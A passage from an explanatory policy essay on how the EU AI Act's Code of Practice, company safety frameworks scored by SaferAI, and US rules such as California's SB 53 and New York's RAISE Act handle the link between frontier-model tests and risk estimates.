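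Neither definition helps a company choose a method. The Code lists example methods for testing, such as question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but it lists none for risk modelling and only formats for risk estimation. One provider might run 100,000 simulations on expert estimates, as SaferAI did for ransomware, while another might simply agree on "moderate" in a meeting. The second provider has probably fallen short of the state of the art, but the Code contains no criterion that would show it. By contrast, an engineer who specifies a SIL 2 shut-off under IEC 61508 knows the range of failure rates it has to meet.

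The AI Office could settle the question case by case. Providers must record why they chose a method and hand over that record on request. If the office rejected a few justifications and published its reasons, providers would learn what it expects.

### Standards, benchmarks and templates

European harmonised standards could fill the gap more formally. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Under Article 55, companies can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists.

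That may take years. The standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and even that work is late. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems to as late as December 2027, depending on whether the standards were ready. International standards aren't a ready substitute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the existing ones for AI mostly address systems built for a narrow purpose.

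*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) is an outside expert's proposal, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and isn't the Commission's position. Vanschoren argues that high capability doesn't always mean high risk, and that a less capable model can still be dangerous. He recommends two triggers for classifying a model as a systemic risk: its general capability and its results on safety benchmarks, which measure how readily it produces harmful outputs. To limit costs, only models that pass a capability threshold, or that companies intend for high-risk uses, would need the more expensive safety tests.

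This would help the AI Office decide which models to examine, but it wouldn't help a provider estimate the risk from one of them, because someone still has to explain what a safety benchmark score implies about the probability of harm. Vanschoren considers the benchmarks for cyberattacks fairly mature and those for manipulation to be at an early stage, and he notes that many safety tests cover only very specific problems.

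METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer, drawn mainly from the Code. A template like this saves a small company a lot of work. But METR doesn't present it as ideal or guarantee that it complies fully, and a company could copy the headings without doing the analysis.

### How company frameworks score

The Code also requires each provider to have a written framework describing how it manages risk. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and more companies followed after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. In December 2025 SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the ransomware model, scored 12 of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

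Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Median | If a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
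| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI mostly described research still to be done. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%.

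SaferAI scored documents, so a company that does careful work without committing to it in writing would get a low score. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. SaferAI helped develop the model framework behind the criteria, so other experts might weight them differently.

The last column is more informative than the ranking because it doesn't depend on any single company's effort. A company that copied its competitors could score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that should connect test results to a risk claim. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while methods of risk analysis for AI are still being developed. If that is right, "state of the art" in risk analysis is currently a low standard.

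SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Under the Code, a signatory has to record how and why it changed its framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. This doesn't stop a company from weakening a commitment.

### American rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new models. A developer has to describe how it sets and applies its thresholds, but it doesn't have to estimate a probability or show that the thresholds keep risk below a particular level. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach.

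At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse risk in January 2025. It advises developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, and then measure the risk against those threats. This comes closer than either state law to requiring a reasoned link between tests and risk, but the guidance is voluntary.

| Rules | Link from tests to risk | What the company must publish | Maximum fine |
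|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Required, in words or numbers | A summary, where necessary | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | The company describes its own approach | Its framework and summaries of its assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
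| US federal guidance | Recommended | Nothing | None |

Europe requires developers to explain their reasoning, but most of that explanation goes to a regulator in confidence. California makes developers publish but leaves the quality of the reasoning up to them. Because a developer in California can also be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague, so that a breach is hard to prove. SaferAI found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

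### Should the law prescribe a method?

The main argument against more detailed rules is that the methods aren't ready. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a lack of stable scientific consensus, and the earlier cases support this. If the Code had required a comparison with expert virologists on a written test, it would have made a legal standard of a measure that o3 passed without clearly helping the novices in Active Site's trial. If it had required SaferAI's method for cyberattacks, providers would have had to rely on benchmarks that were quickly becoming too easy for the best models. A compulsory numerical limit might also encourage companies to underestimate risk.

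The drafters tried to avoid this by describing what an assessment has to achieve and leaving the technique open. A provider may use a different method if it can show an equal or better result. Samwald and his fellow chairs also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They wanted the AI Office to give continuous guidance between reviews, with emergency changes to the chapter in rare cases. The field changes a lot in two years, so the guidance would matter more than the reviews.

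The methods are too immature to justify prescribing a formula, but providers should still have to explain their ratings. Whatever method a provider uses, the AI Office could require it to state the range of probabilities behind each verbal rating, mark which numbers are judgments, and name the assumption that would change the decision if it were wrong. These requirements don't depend on a particular benchmark and wouldn't go out of date when a new model appears.

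Leaving the method open makes the regulator's job harder, because it has to judge each company's argument on its merits instead of checking it against a formula. In 2025 the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended faster hiring and much higher pay for technical staff. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. METR took more than seven weeks to review one section of one Anthropic report, and the AI Office will have to review whole reports from every provider, with updates every six months.
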